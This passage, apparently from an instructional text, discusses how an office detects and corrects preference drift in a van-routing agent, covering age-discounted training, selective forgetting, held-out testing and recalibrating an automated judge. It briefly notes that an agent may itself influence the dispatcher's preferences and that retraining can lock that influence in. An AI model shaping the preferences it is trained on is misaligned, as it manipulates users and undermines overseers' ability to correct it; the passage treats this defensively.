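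If the dispatcher has made a considered revision, the tester should ask new questions near the suspected value of w. In the simple van agent, someone can then set w to 5. For a system that learns from a large store of comparisons, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving old answers less weight. Its training method multiplies an answer's weight by γ, a number below 1, for each time step since the answer was given. With a γ of 0.9 per month, an answer counts 28% as much as one given a year later. In tests with simulated changes, models trained this way clearly outperformed models that treated all answers equally, and they did no worse when preferences stayed the same.

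Discounting by age also weakens answers that are still correct. The dispatcher may have changed their mind about schools but not about narrow streets. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested a way to forget selectively. When a prediction is more wrong than usual for a user, their program becomes less certain about the features involved and explores alternatives there, without changing its confidence in other features. They had it choose between answers from 21 language models for 1,500 users, with simulated changes in preference. It scored 4 points higher than always picking the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything evenly.

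Both methods follow the newest evidence, which is risky if the agent produced that evidence. Carroll and colleagues warn that even regular retraining can lock in an influenced preference, because the person will restate it. Until the office knows why w fell, it should keep the old answers and not automatically retrain on the new ones.

If a feature is missing, the tester needs new data before retraining. Once the agent can represent lighting, the tester has to find out how many minutes an unlit street is worth. The preference for R over P shows only that it is more than eight. The tester should also estimate w again, because the old value may partly reflect a dislike of dark roads.

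When the cause is unclear or a mistake could be serious, the office can restrict the agent while it investigates. For example, it could require a dispatcher's approval for unlit streets after dark and leave other trips alone. The restriction should be narrow, since people with a long queue of requests tend to stop reading them. The restriction also keeps the agent's worst choices out of the work log, so the tester has to check any repair in a simulator before lifting it.

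The office can retrain the agent on some of the cases that revealed the fault, but it should keep others hidden for testing, as it does with its stored test. It should keep all cases from the same district or road in the same group, because cases from the same junction may be nearly identical. If the retrained agent gets 98% of the training cases right but only 80% of the hidden ones, it has probably learned the particular cases rather than the preference behind them.

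The same applies to the judge. If someone rewrites its instructions until it agrees with the anchor cases, its gap on those cases will shrink even if it still misjudges other cases. *Who Drifted* keeps the anchors out of the main monitor's calibration, and Kong and colleagues used held-out examples to measure the effect of retuning. After any change to the judge, the tester should record a new baseline on the anchors before restarting the anchor alarm, since the old baseline was measured with the previous version of the judge.
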